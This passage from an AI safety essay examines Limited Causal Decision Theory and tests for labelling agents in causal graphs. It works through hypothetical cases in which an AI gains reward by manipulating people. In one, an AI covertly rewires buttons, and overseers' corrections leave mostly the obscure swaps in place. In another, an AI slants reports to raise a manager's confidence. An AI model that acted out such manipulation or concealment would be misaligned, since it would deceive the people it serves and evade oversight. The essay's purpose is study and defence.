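Any mistake in the first step carries over into the list. An arrow straight from the AI's action to its payoff may stand for several things that nobody drew, even if it looks harmless. *Counterfactual control incentives* discusses this problem for a related kind of cut, using an AI that earns money from a player's purchases and has an incentive to change how the player ranks the items. The proposed fix scores the AI on what the purchases would have been with the original ranking, everything else being equal. But "everything else being equal" is ambiguous until someone specifies which other variables stay fixed. In the office graph, the direct arrow from the report to the payoff could similarly hide an effect on the manager's trust in the AI.

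### Rewired buttons

The clearest gap in LCDT exists even when every agent is labelled correctly. Joe Collman raised it in the comments with an example in which one party rewires two buttons to swap their effects. Whoever presses a button makes the same choice as before but gets a different result.

Suppose a person presses the button she intends with probability 0.9, and otherwise presses the other one. The AI gets 10 points if the result is the one she didn't intend and none if it is the one she intended, and it loses 1 point for swapping the wires. If it leaves the wires alone, its expected score is 0.1 × 10 = 1. If it swaps them, its expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

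The person is correctly labelled throughout. Her press and the wiring both have arrows into the result, but the wiring has no arrow into her press because she can't see it. LCDT therefore cuts no arrows and doesn't use the prior over the AI's own action, so the AI decides exactly as an ordinary causal decision-maker would.

If *p* is the chance that she presses the intended button and *c* is the number of points the AI loses by making the swap, the AI gains 10(2*p* − 1) − *c* by swapping. With *c* = 1, the gain is zero at *p* = 0.55 and 7 at *p* = 0.9. So the better an AI can predict people, the more it can gain this way. Collman described the general method as anticipating someone's action and adding an adaptor after it. An AI that could wire both buttons to its preferred result would score 9 after the same deduction whichever one she pressed, so it would not need the prediction.

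The committee's voting rule in the earlier example works the same way, since it changes the outcome that a given set of votes produces. The settings of an approval form would too, if an AI could change them so that choosing "decline" released the funds after thirty days.

### Whether anyone would notice the swap

Adam Shimi replied that he hadn't thought about this situation. His first reaction was to call it "myopic defection" rather than deception. He argued that an LCDT agent would reveal the swap to an overseer because it doesn't think its actions affect the overseer. Collman preferred to say that the agent wouldn't spend effort on hiding the swap, since it has no incentive to hide or reveal it. He was content with that because active efforts to deceive were the main worry.

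Shimi's reply holds when the wires are visible. Suppose the person always notices an open swap and adjusts, so she still gets the result she wants with probability 0.9. The AI can also hide the swap, which raises the total penalty to 3. In the LCDT column below, the AI's prior gives probability 1 to leaving the wires alone.

| Action | Ordinary reckoning | LCDT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the wires alone | 1 | 1 |
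| Swap them openly | 0 | 8 |
| Swap them and hide it | 6 | 6 |

An ordinary causal decision-maker hides the swap. The LCDT agent swaps the wires in plain view because LCDT has cut the arrow from the wires to her press. It expects 8 but gets 0 on average. The prior matters here, because if it gives an open swap a probability of one half, the AI expects her to press each button half the time and leaves the wires alone. An overseer who watches the open swap in training will see what the AI is trying to do.

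Collman had anticipated this answer in his original comment. He agreed that many such swaps would be easy to detect and fix in training, but pointed out that this correction would leave the ones overseers didn't notice. Suppose an AI makes 100 swaps, half of them obvious and half obscure. Overseers notice 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the obscure ones, and each correction removes only the swap that prompted it. After one round, an average of 2.5 obvious swaps and 40 obscure ones remain, so the obscure share rises from 50% to 94%. After three rounds, about 26 swaps remain, nearly all obscure.

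In this example, the AI hasn't concealed anything, and the corrections alone produce a system whose remaining swaps are hard to see. The outcome is better if a correction teaches something general, for instance by changing the goal that made the swaps worth 10 points, but nothing in LCDT ensures that. Shimi agreed that it was crucial to ask what to do after catching bad behaviour in training. He said that LCDT only aims to make the behaviour show up in training, and that he didn't know how to solve the rest of the problem.

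Collman himself thought LCDT would need the AI to ignore its influence on the effects of other agents' decisions, as well as on the decisions themselves. The obvious way to do this, cutting every arrow from the AI into anything downstream of a labelled decision, would stop the swap but also the task LCDT was meant for. An imitator of HCH gets utility from matching what the simulated people would output, so its utility is downstream of their decisions. Evan Hubinger relied on this when he explained that an LCDT agent can influence such a node as long as it doesn't do so through the people. The wider cut would remove that influence too, leaving the imitator no reason to match HCH.

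A narrower repair is to mark the wires as delicate under a path-specific objective and hold them at their original setting. Swapping the wires then scores 1 − 1 = 0, and leaving them alone scores 1. This works for any object the designer thinks of in advance but not for others, which is a serious limit when the AI can look for adaptors the designer missed.

### Leaving something for a later self

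An LCDT agent can also change what its own later decisions bring about. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* gives the example of a paperclip factory. The agent can't count on influencing its later self, but it can start building the factory and expect, based on its prior, that its later self will continue. The half-built factory is part of the surroundings, and no other agent stands between the factory and the paperclips.

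The graph is the same as in the rewired buttons example, except that the agent's later decision replaces the button press. If starting to build the factory costs 2, a finished one is worth 10, and the prior probability that the later self will finish the job is *q*, starting is worthwhile whenever *q* is above 0.2. LCDT therefore permits some long-term plans, depending on the prior.

A commenter suggested a prior under which the AI expects to do nothing after the current decision. Such an AI would never start the factory. But the commenter worried that it would also have no reason to gather information or work through a problem, since thinking takes many steps and the AI expects to stop after this one. Shimi called this a fair concern for agents that solve problems directly, and turned instead to using LCDT for simulation. He also didn't know where the prior should come from. The post suggests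 that efforts to rule out plans like the factory one could begin by characterising the priors that allow them.

### Beliefs that reach the payoff without a choice

A person's beliefs can affect an AI's reward even if she never decides anything. Suppose a company rewards its AI according to how confident the manager feels about a project, and software estimates her confidence from how she reads and reacts to the AI's report. Her confidence is 0.4 after an honest report and 0.9 after a slanted one. With 10 points for full confidence and the usual 1-point deduction for slanting, the honest report scores 4 and the slanted one 8. Although her approval has a label in the AI's causal model, the report affects the score through her confidence without passing through her approval.

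If the company instead asks her for a rating and labels it as a decision, LCDT cuts the arrow into the rating. With a prior of one half on each report and a rating that matches her confidence, the AI expects 6.5 points for an honest report and 5.5 for a slanted one. Her belief is the same in both setups, so the designer has to trace how it affects the payoff.

There is a strong temptation to have a sensor supply the reward instead of a person. In one test problem in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a human gives 1 point of approval for the right action. LCDT cuts the link to the human, so the agent is indifferent between right and wrong actions. In a variant where the approval comes from directly comparing the agent's output with the right action, LCDT cuts nothing and the agent chooses correctly. Holtman reached a similar result for reinforcement learning. If a person supplies the reward,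 the agent becomes useless because it estimates that any random policy does equally well, but if a sensor or some software supplies it, LCDT "may perform very well".

Holtman's example was meant to protect bystanders, and it makes sense for them because the sensor doesn't measure them. But a designer who finds that LCDT makes an AI ignore people's ratings may replace the ratings with a measurement of the same people. The AI then becomes useful again partly because it has regained a reason to influence them.

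Labelling the manager's confidence as an agent would block this route of influence, consistent with the earlier conclusion that LCDT has to cut the arrows into every part of a person. But nobody would naturally call a level of confidence a decision, so a labelling process that looks for choices will tend to miss it. Path-specific objectives suit this case better because they don't require the designer to decide whether a belief is an agent. Farquhar and colleagues give political beliefs as a possible example of delicate state. If the designer marks the manager's confidence as delicate and makes the honest report the default, the honest report scores 4 and the slanted one scores 3.

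### Tools with someone inside

The purchasing tool in the table passes each request to a clerk, though it looks like a function that takes a request and returns an approval or a refusal. The clerk approves a plain request with probability 0.2 and one that falsely claims to be urgent with probability 0.7. If an approval adds 10 to the AI's score and the false claim subtracts 1, the plain request scores 2 on average and the false one scores 6. An AI that has seen only the tool's inputs and outputs can learn these probabilities accurately without representing the clerk. The same is true if another AI system reads the requests instead.

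As with the assistant who summarised reports, failing to label the clerk as an agent matters only if the tool can spend money without confirmation from a manager who is labelled as one. So for each tool, it helps to find out who or what reads the AI's message, whether that reader chooses the output, and whether the output can affect the payoff without another labelled decision.

Many tools combine fixed rules with human decisions. Suppose software settles 70% of requests by approving every complete form and rejecting the rest, and a clerk handles the other 30%. Her approval depends on whether the AI claims the request is urgent, but not on whether the form is complete. If the tool has no label, a false claim of urgency gains the AI 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5 points, more than the 1 point it loses by making the claim, so it makes it. If the whole tool has a label, the AI stops making false claims,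 but it also stops filling in the form, since it expects the same result either way. Splitting the tool into two nodes and labelling only the clerk avoids both problems. Completing the form is still worth 7 points through the fixed rule, and claiming urgency is worth nothing.

### A reward device that someone else installed

In the routes so far, the AI influences other people. A commenter on the LCDT post described the reverse, in which a "bad agent" influences the AI through a very simple reward function that checks what the AI did and rewards one particular action. The commenter said such a function surely wouldn't count as an agent.

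In the office, a supplier who wants the project to go ahead might install a script that adds 2 points to the AI's score for a slanted report. The AI's causal model correctly labels the manager as an agent, so without the script the honest report scores 5.5 and the slanted one 4.5. With the script, the slanted report scores 6.5 and the AI writes it. After the manager reads it, her real chance of approving the project rises from 0.3 to 0.8, so the supplier has influenced her through the AI even though the AI places no value on influencing her.

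LCDT cuts nothing here because the supplier's decision came before the AI's choice, and the path from that choice through the script to the payoff contains no decision. If the supplier instead read each report and decided whether to pay, that decision would be downstream of the AI's choice. If it were labelled as an agent's decision, LCDT would cut the link to it, and the AI would expect no gain from earning the payment. So the supplier gets around the rule by automating the payment.

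In the commenter's version, the bad agent runs 1,000 simulated copies of the LCDT agent and rewards each copy for taking the action the bad agent favours. It doesn't need access to the real office, because an AI that can't tell whether it is the original or a copy may act to get the reward. If the AI considers all 1,001 possibilities equally likely and honesty is worth 1 point more in the real office, any bonus above a thousandth of a point for slanting would change its choice. If it gave the simulations a total probability of only 0.1, the bonus would have to be more than 9 points.

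The commenter added that this could also undo LCDT's result in the game with training and deployment stages. The suggested remedies were to give the AI better prior beliefs, so that it doesn't take such simulations seriously, or to use a different decision theory. The first remedy does little about the script in the office, because the AI is right to believe that the script exists. Someone tracing routes of influence would have to find the script and ask who put it there, even though that person's decision isn't on the route.

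### Is rewiring manipulation?

Rewiring the buttons doesn't affect the person's reasoning. The working definition of manipulation used so far requires influencing someone's decision by bypassing their reasoning, so swapping the wires isn't manipulation. One could argue, then, that LCDT still prevents manipulation as promised.

Other accounts are broader. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Faden and Beauchamp with Nancy King, lists manipulation of options, manipulation of information and psychological manipulation as separate types. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* describes the book as containing one of the earliest sustained philosophical discussions of manipulation. Joel Rudinow's 1978 account also concerns options. According to *Manipulative Actions*, it describes one person manoeuvring another into a situation where she has very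 limited options.

These categories only partly match LCDT's cuts. If the AI changes what the manager believes in order to change her decision, the route passes through her decision and LCDT closes it. If it changes her options for the same purpose, say by attaching a bonus to approval, LCDT closes that route too. It leaves open the changes to her options that pay off without any change in what she decides. (An action that removes an option altogether, like burning the kite, brings difficulties of its own.)

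Rewiring doesn't fit Rudinow's description very well when the AI only swaps the buttons, because the person can still get either result and just doesn't know which button brings which. Wiring both buttons to the same result fits better, since she then has one option that looks like two.

The swap is closer to deception. She believed that the left button would do what it had always done, and she was right until the AI moved the wires. A lie would have left her with the same mistaken belief, though the AI made her belief false by changing the facts rather than what she believed. The effect on consent is much the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people commonly think manipulation undermines the validity of consent, which is why medical ethicists took an interest in it. If someone swaps a patient's consent form for another as she signs, she hasn't consented to the second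 operation, however clearly she was thinking.

The AI's behavior fits some definitions of manipulation that focus on the manipulator better than others. Carroll and colleagues note that some require the manipulator to benefit, and the AI gains 7 points by swapping. They also mention another common approach, which treats manipulation as pressure to get someone to do something. The AI puts no pressure on the person at the buttons and depends on her doing what she would have done anyway.

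Not every such case should be called manipulation, however. Holtman imagined a football-playing agent with a stronger shot to the left, facing a goalkeeper who has to move before seeing the ball. The keeper expects a shot to the left and goes that way, so the agent shoots right. Holtman first argued that this was a form of deception. Someone replied that it hardly counted, because the shot reveals what the agent wants instead of hiding it. Holtman granted that he mostly reserved the word for plans that first create a false belief and then exploit it.

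The striker predicts the keeper's choice, does not influence it, and changes its outcome, as the AI does with the buttons. But a keeper expects the striker to try this, while someone pressing a button expects the wiring to stay the same. A causal graph with agent labels cannot record these expectations, so the person tracing the routes has to supply them.

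## Testing whether a node is an agent, and how each test errs

Tracing routes of influence only works if the agent labels on the graph are right. The purchasing tool looks like software but includes a human clerk, so someone has to test it to find the right label. A test of agency is a classifier, so it can miss an agent or mistake an ordinary object for one.

Researchers have proposed three main tests, which need different kinds of access to the node. The causal test changes what the node's actions lead to and checks whether its behaviour adapts, so it needs experiments. The compression test compares two explanations of the node's past behaviour, a goal and a list of fixed reactions, and needs only a record of that behaviour. The graded measure scores how well a goal predicts the behaviour, and needs a way to try other behaviours in the same environment.

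### Changing what an action leads to

Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed the causal test in *Discovering Agents*. They count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour after learning that its actions now affect the world in a different way. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition for AI systems and calls the property "functional agency".

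The worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. The mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. Suppose the experimenter makes the ice so bad that *p* falls to 0.25. Going right now succeeds with probability 0.3 and going left with probability 0.7, so a mouse that knows about the ice switches to the left. Moving the cheese so that *q* is 0.1 has the same effect. A clockwork mouse would go right every time.

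The test can miss a real agent if the experimenter chooses the change badly. Going right beats going left by (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), which is 0.4 at the start. If *p* falls only to 0.6, going right is still better by 0.16, so the mouse has no reason to switch. If the experimenter lowers *p* to 0.25 and *q* to 0.1 together, the two changes cancel out and the difference is 0.4 again.

The mouse also has to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it in the same grid many times so that it can learn from earlier rounds. If the experimenter moves the cheese just once, after the mouse has formed a habit, the mouse goes right as usual, which is no evidence that it isn't an agent. People are easier to inform. You could tell the manager that, until Friday, a fault in the form means that choosing "approve" will reject the project. If she wants the project and picks "decline",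 she passes the test.

### From experiments to labels

The full algorithm labels every node in a graph. It gives each node a mechanism variable. The mechanism variable for the mouse's choice is the mouse's rule for picking a direction, and those for the mouse's position and payoff are *p* and *q*. The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Find the arrows. Hold everything fixed except two variables, vary one of them, and draw an arrow if the other responds. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanism variables.
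2. Pick out the mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms. The mouse's rule responds both to the ice and to where the cheese is likely to be.
3. Check whether the system cares about the variable for its own sake, by disconnecting that variable from everything downstream and seeing whether the response persists. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse ignores the ice, so the ice mattered only as a means. The payoff has nothing downstream, so the response to the cheese persists.
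4. Check whether the response has a purpose, by disconnecting the responding node from everything downstream of it. If the mouse's choice no longer moves the mouse, it should stop responding to the cheese.
5. Where a response passes both checks, label the responding node a decision and the node it responds to a utility. Label everything else a chance node. Decisions and utilities that such responses connect belong to the same agent.

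Kenton and colleagues prove that this recovers exactly the right graph under five assumptions:

- Every decision has a payoff of its own downstream, and separate agents don't share payoffs.
- Agents respond in the best possible way to every change.
- They break ties the same way each time, so they never switch without a reason.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of something downstream.
- The experimenter can make any node respond to its causes in any way at all, with the agents aware of it.

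These are strong assumptions for an office. People often respond imperfectly, and nobody can change every form and tool at will and have the staff believe the changes. The fourth assumption also rules out false positives from objects that adapt because something else keeps adjusting them, like a recommender's model of its users. Under milder conditions, the algorithm still finds an agent's decisions but may flag other nodes too. The graph then only has to include a node that matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour, either the agent's payoff or a node on the path to it. The experimenter also needs changes that alter the agent's best choice and that the agent can respond to.

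The number of experiments is another obstacle. The mouse graph has three nodes and three mechanism variables, which makes 30 ordered pairs to check, each with the other four variables held at various settings. A graph with 50 nodes would have 9,900 pairs, each with 98 other variables to hold fixed. Faster search procedures exist, but they require additional assumptions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, describe the algorithm as theoretical rather than practical.

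### Mistakes the causal test makes

The algorithm misses an agent whose action doesn't affect its own payoff. In the example from *Discovering Agents*, each of two agents makes a choice that affects only the other's payoff, so the algorithm labels both agents as chance nodes.

Suppose a clerk approves a supplier's invoices and cares only about being invited on the supplier's annual trip. The supplier chooses its guests based on which clerks tend to approve, without looking at particular approvals. The clerk therefore benefits from his habit of approving, but not from any single approval. The algorithm would label his approval a chance node, and an LCDT agent would then make plans that work by influencing him, just as it would with a printer.

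The algorithm also errs when a person and a robot work towards a shared payoff, because it treats all their decisions as belonging to a single agent. This error doesn't harm LCDT, which cuts the links to every other labelled decision regardless of whose it is.

The labels also depend on which variables the graph includes. Kenton and colleagues consider a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is labelled a decision and correctness is its payoff. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer is labelled a decision, because a change in the temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the thermometer is labelled the payoff. In general, omitting a decision makes its children look like decisions, and omitting a payoff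 makes its parents look like payoffs.

Under LCDT, leaving out a person's decision can do less damage than including it without an agent label. Suppose the office graph omits the manager's decision but includes the approval letter she signs. The agent label then moves to the letter, and LCDT cuts the arrow into the letter, which still blocks the route through the manager. But a modeller who sees a letter labelled as an agent may well think the label is a mistake and remove it, which reopens the route.

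Whether the algorithm finds an agent also depends on the graph's level of detail. *Discovering Agents* describes a program that repeatedly picks an option, gets a reward and learns from it. If the graph shows each round separately, an arrow runs from the first reward to the program's rule for choosing in the second round. The algorithm doesn't accept arrows from ordinary nodes to mechanisms, so it returns an error. Once the modeller merges the rounds, the arrow runs between two mechanisms and the algorithm finds the agent. MacDermott and colleagues add that a modeller can draw the mouse's situation with or without mechanism variables. The algorithm finds an agent only in the drawing that has them, though the causal relations are essentially the same.

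### Thermostats, frozen policies and language models

A thermostat that turns on a heater when the room is cold will keep doing so even if someone modifies the heater to blow cold air. It doesn't adapt, so by the causal test it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would blow cold air, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

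Kenton and colleagues treat trained AI systems the same way. They count the training process as an agent, because reinforcement learning in a different environment would have produced a different policy. The resulting policy is usually frozen after training, and a frozen policy generally isn't an agent. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But it makes labelling an office graph awkward, because the graph contains a finished policy whose training is already over.

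Language models that adapt within a conversation are a harder case, which *Discovering Agents* doesn't cover. One could extend its definition to them in two ways. Suppose a message tells the model that a tool now works differently. If the message is treated as just another input, the model isn't an agent, because its weights already fix how it responds to every possible conversation. If the message is treated as how the model learns that its actions now have different consequences, the model is an agent, because it adapts its use of the tool to that change.

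The second reading is better for drawing up agent labels. The first would also exclude people, since one could describe a person as a fixed rule that turns all their past experience into their next action. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because people adjust when you tell them about a change in plain language. Language models can do this too.

To test a model that handles purchase requests, you could tell it that the "approve" and "reject" commands have swapped effects, without telling it what to do. If it swaps its commands to get the same results as before, it has adapted for the sake of the result. If the model keeps no memory between conversations, you would have to repeat the message in each new one.

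A model could fail this test and still be an agent. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how fully models used their abilities towards a given goal in block-arranging tasks. Most fell short, and even the most goal-directed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, appeared to fall somewhat short on some tasks. Prompts meant to motivate the models made only a modest difference. These models are old now, so their scores aren't a guide to current ones. But a system that has a goal and doesn't always act on it violates the assumption that agents respond in the best possible way, so a single failure to adapt is weak evidence that a system has no goal.

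### Agent or device

The compression test is older. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we explain some things by physical mechanism and others by beliefs and desires. They call something a device if a rule from inputs to outputs describes it best, and an agent if a goal does. Starting from even odds, they compute

P(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

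where *A* is the average probability that the possible agents give to the observed behaviour, and *D* is the average for the possible devices.

One experiment applied the test to a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device picks its move from what is in front of it and its own last move, which allows about 10¹⁴ different devices. An agent heads for one of the balloons, with some rate of mistakes. The test classified a triangle that ran in circles or followed the walls as a device. It classified one that went straight to a balloon as an agent, with odds of about 940 to 1. Even a triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was classified as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

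Another triangle set off for one balloon, changed course before reaching it and went to a different one. The test classified it as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues had included agents that switch goals. With single-goal agents alone, the odds in favour of a device would have been about a trillion to one. The test therefore misses agents whose goals nobody thought to list, and people have many such goals.

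Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that one can sensibly describe as having a goal. Orseau and colleagues explain that it is a borderline case because "start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. They count a frozen policy as an agent more readily than Kenton and colleagues do. Their example is the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo. The network can play well without searching ahead, but describing it mechanically takes a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

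*Discovering Agents* makes two objections to the compression test. One is that the test can't tell agents from devices when there are few possible behaviours, because even a mechanical description is then very short. Suppose a manager reads a report that is either honest or slanted, then approves or declines. She can follow only four fixed rules: always approve, never approve, approve only honest reports, or approve only slanted ones. If the test gives equal weight to these four rules and to four goals, each of which makes a different rule the best, then the rules and the goals give every record of her decisions the same probability. P(agent) therefore stays at one half however long you watch her.

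The other objection is that the test uses only a system's actual behavior, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent because the rock is exactly the right size to reduce the flow. The causal test avoids this mistake because its result depends on what would happen if the pipe were wider.

### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the verdict with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They take a goal and work out, for each level of competence, the most random behaviour that reaches that level. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's choices than random guessing does:

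MEG = average log-probability under the best model − log(1 / number of options)

Their mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best model gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because that is just as unlikely to be an accident.

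By this measure, the manager in the office example is only slightly goal-directed, even though a slanted report raises her chance of approving from 0.3 to 0.8. She scores about 0.14 if the two reports are equally common and the measure may use any goal that depends on the report and the funding. A filter that passed reports at the same two rates would get the same score, because the measure uses only the probabilities.

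MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent must reach a goal in the far corner without falling off a cliff along the top row, and wind pushes it one square towards the edge with probability 0.3. They scored policies that acted at random some of the time, first against the true reward and then against the best-fitting reward a neural network could find.

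| Rate of random behaviour | Score against the true reward | Score against the best reward found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

A second experiment scored optimal policies for goals of one to four squares. The scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 when measured against the true reward. Easier goals generally gave lower scores because more policies do well at them by chance. The scores stayed between 32 and 36 when measured against the best reward found. The agent always went for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better.

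The two experiments together suggest that a fairly small amount of erratic behaviour can make an agent hard to recognise. Against the true reward of the one-square goal, the optimal policy scored 37.8, while the policy with a rate of 0.1 scored only 2.4. Searching over possible rewards still gave the second policy 26.1, so the search is the safer way to look for agents. But it isn't guaranteed to find the best reward. It gave the optimal policy only 34.3, less than the 37.8 from the true reward.

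The choice of target also affects the score. If you score a deterministic system against its own outputs, it always gets the maximum, so MacDermott and colleagues say you would learn little by measuring a language model against the text it writes. If you leave out the variable the system optimizes for, the score can be misleadingly low. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if one makes a different first move and ends up in a different part of the environment.

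Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the measure assumes a single agent in an otherwise random world. They imagine two mice in one grid that watch each other and choose at the same time. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious problem for testing people who respond to each other, such as members of a committee. They also argue that one can't say exactly what a goal is, since the mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. That matters less for agent labels, because LCDT depends only on whether a node is an agent's decision.

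### The same cases under all three tests

Applying the definitions to the same five cases shows where the tests disagree.

| Case | Causal test | Compression test | Graded measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Non-agent, unless the graph includes its design | Borderline | High score |
| Frozen game-playing policy | Non-agent, unless the graph includes its training | Agent | High score |
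| Rock that exactly fits a pipe | Non-agent | May be flagged | High score |
| Manager with one yes-or-no decision | Agent, if she adapts | Can't tell | 0.69 at most |
| Clerk who gains from his reputation | Missed | Missed | Zero |

The rock gets a high score because the graded measure, like the compression test, doesn't account for what would happen in a different world. If the rock could have been any of ten sizes and only one blocks the pipe, it gets the maximum score of ln 10, or about 2.3.

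The clerk scores zero because, as MacDermott and colleagues prove, a system scores zero for any payoff its choices can't affect. The compression test misses him for a similar reason. If no single approval changes whether he goes on the trip, every choice is equally good for that goal, so knowing the goal doesn't help predict what he will do. Labelling a node an agent whenever any of the three tests flags it would therefore still miss him. To find him, you would have to redraw the graph to cover many approvals and show the supplier responding to them.

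### Testing the mechanism instead of the behaviour

Looking inside a system might avoid some of these errors. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a neural network might show which variables its goals concern, even in situations it hasn't encountered. Rajcic and Søgaard tested a simple version of this idea by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then training classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. Two toy tasks and classifiers that saw only raw weights are weak support for such a broad conclusion, but the result is a reason not to expect an easy way of reading goals off a network.

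Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rule by which it turns inputs into outputs. Having a memory isn't enough. They simulated a thermostat, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past inputs) and a memristor with extra parts that let it adapt. The thermostat had no memory, and the plain memristor repeated the same loop. Only the adaptive memristor met the condition, because its loop gradually drifted.

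The adaptive memristor meets the condition, but nobody thinks it is an agent, so the condition can at best show that an object is not an agent. The thermostat simulation is weak evidence about thermostats, because its switch followed an outside timer and ignored the input. It is also hard to distinguish a memory from a changing rule. Kagan and colleagues say that the plain memristor's rule is fixed because its equations stay the same while its internal state changes. But the adaptive memristor's equations stay the same too, and it only has more internal quantities that change. A language model's conversation so far could likewise count either as memory or as part of the rule.

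### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no test can avoid choices like this one, because four properties that a system needs to be an agent each depend on a choice by the observer.

- **A boundary.** A person using a stick could be one system with the stick or a separate one.
- **Being the source of its own actions.** *Discovering Agents* tests for something close to this, and its answer depends on which variables are in the graph.
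- **A goal.** You could say that a broken thermostat which always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so you need some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- **Adapting to inputs.** A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which counts as adapting on one view, but it always gives the same output for the same input, so on another view it never adapts.

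Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. Kagan and colleagues reject the conclusion because it would make agency depend on someone's perspective instead of being an objective feature of the system.

That objection has less force when the purpose is to label a graph. A label always belongs to a node in a particular graph, and for LCDT the frame that matters is the causal model the AI plans with. However, two accurate models of the same office can produce different labels, and the AI behaves differently under each. Anyone who tests a node should therefore record the variables, level of detail and time span they used. If any of these later change in the AI's model, the old result may no longer apply.

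### Error rates

Published error rates for these tests are hard to find. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) comes closest, with two toy cases where the right answer is known in advance. Its measure is empowerment, which is how much information, in bits, a system's choices can pass on to the future state of its surroundings. A system with only one possible action correctly scored 0 bits. In the other case, an outside schedule determined what happened. When the model wrongly treated the schedule as the system's choice, the system scored 1 bit, the same as for a free choice between two options. Under the correct model, it scored 0. The calculation was exact both times, so the false positive came entirely from how the modeller had represented the system.

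Someone could estimate a test's real error rates in the same way, by running it on many nodes whose labels they already know. Even if the test found all 20 of 20 known agents, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The known agents would also have to include difficult ones, like the clerk who wants to go on the supplier's trip, or the estimated miss rate would be too low.

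## Rechecking safety analyses that drew an agent as something else

Researchers often defend an AI design by drawing its causal graph and arguing that the system has no incentive to influence some person or object in it. One wrong label or missing arrow can make a manipulative system look safe, so the graph needs to be checked before anyone relies on it.

### The path test

The usual test looks for instrumental control incentives. Everitt and colleagues define one by comparing two expected payoffs:

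E[U(X_*d*) | *o*] ≠ E[U | *o*]

The right-hand side is the expected payoff when the AI observes *o* and follows an optimal policy. The left-hand side is calculated the same way, except that the variable X responds as if the AI had chosen *d*. If some *d* makes the two sides differ under every optimal policy, the AI has an incentive to control X.

In the office example with an unlabelled manager, the AI's best choice is to slant the report, for an average payoff of 7. If the AI sent the slanted report but the manager responded as if she had read an honest one, the average payoff would fall to 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2, so the AI has an incentive to control her decision. The same change to an archive copy that nobody reads would leave the payoff at 7.

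In a graph with one decision, an analyst can rule out an incentive to influence X without any numbers, by showing that no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Finding a path is less informative. In scalable oversight, for instance, a helper AI advises the person who gives feedback to a learning system. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* points out that the person's preferences still lie on a path from the system's behaviour to the feedback. The helper may make manipulation harder, but the incentive remains, and the path test can't measure how much weaker it has become.

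The most worrying errors are therefore those that omit a path, which can also make a system appear to lack intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from controlling a variable. Both require a path from the agent's decision to the outcome or variable in question, so a diagram that leaves out that path rules out both.

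The path test doesn't depend on whether X is an agent. The AI has the same incentive to influence the manager whether her node is a decision or a chance node, although under LCDT her label determines where the cut is made. Before any cuts, only the labels of the system under study matter, because they determine where its paths start and end.

### An actor drawn as a non-agent

In the actor-critic system introduced earlier, the actor follows the critic's estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Its action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward. *Discovering Agents* treats the critic's estimate for the chosen action as the actor's payoff. The critic's own payoff is

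−(reward − estimate for the chosen action)²

which is highest when the estimate is exactly right.

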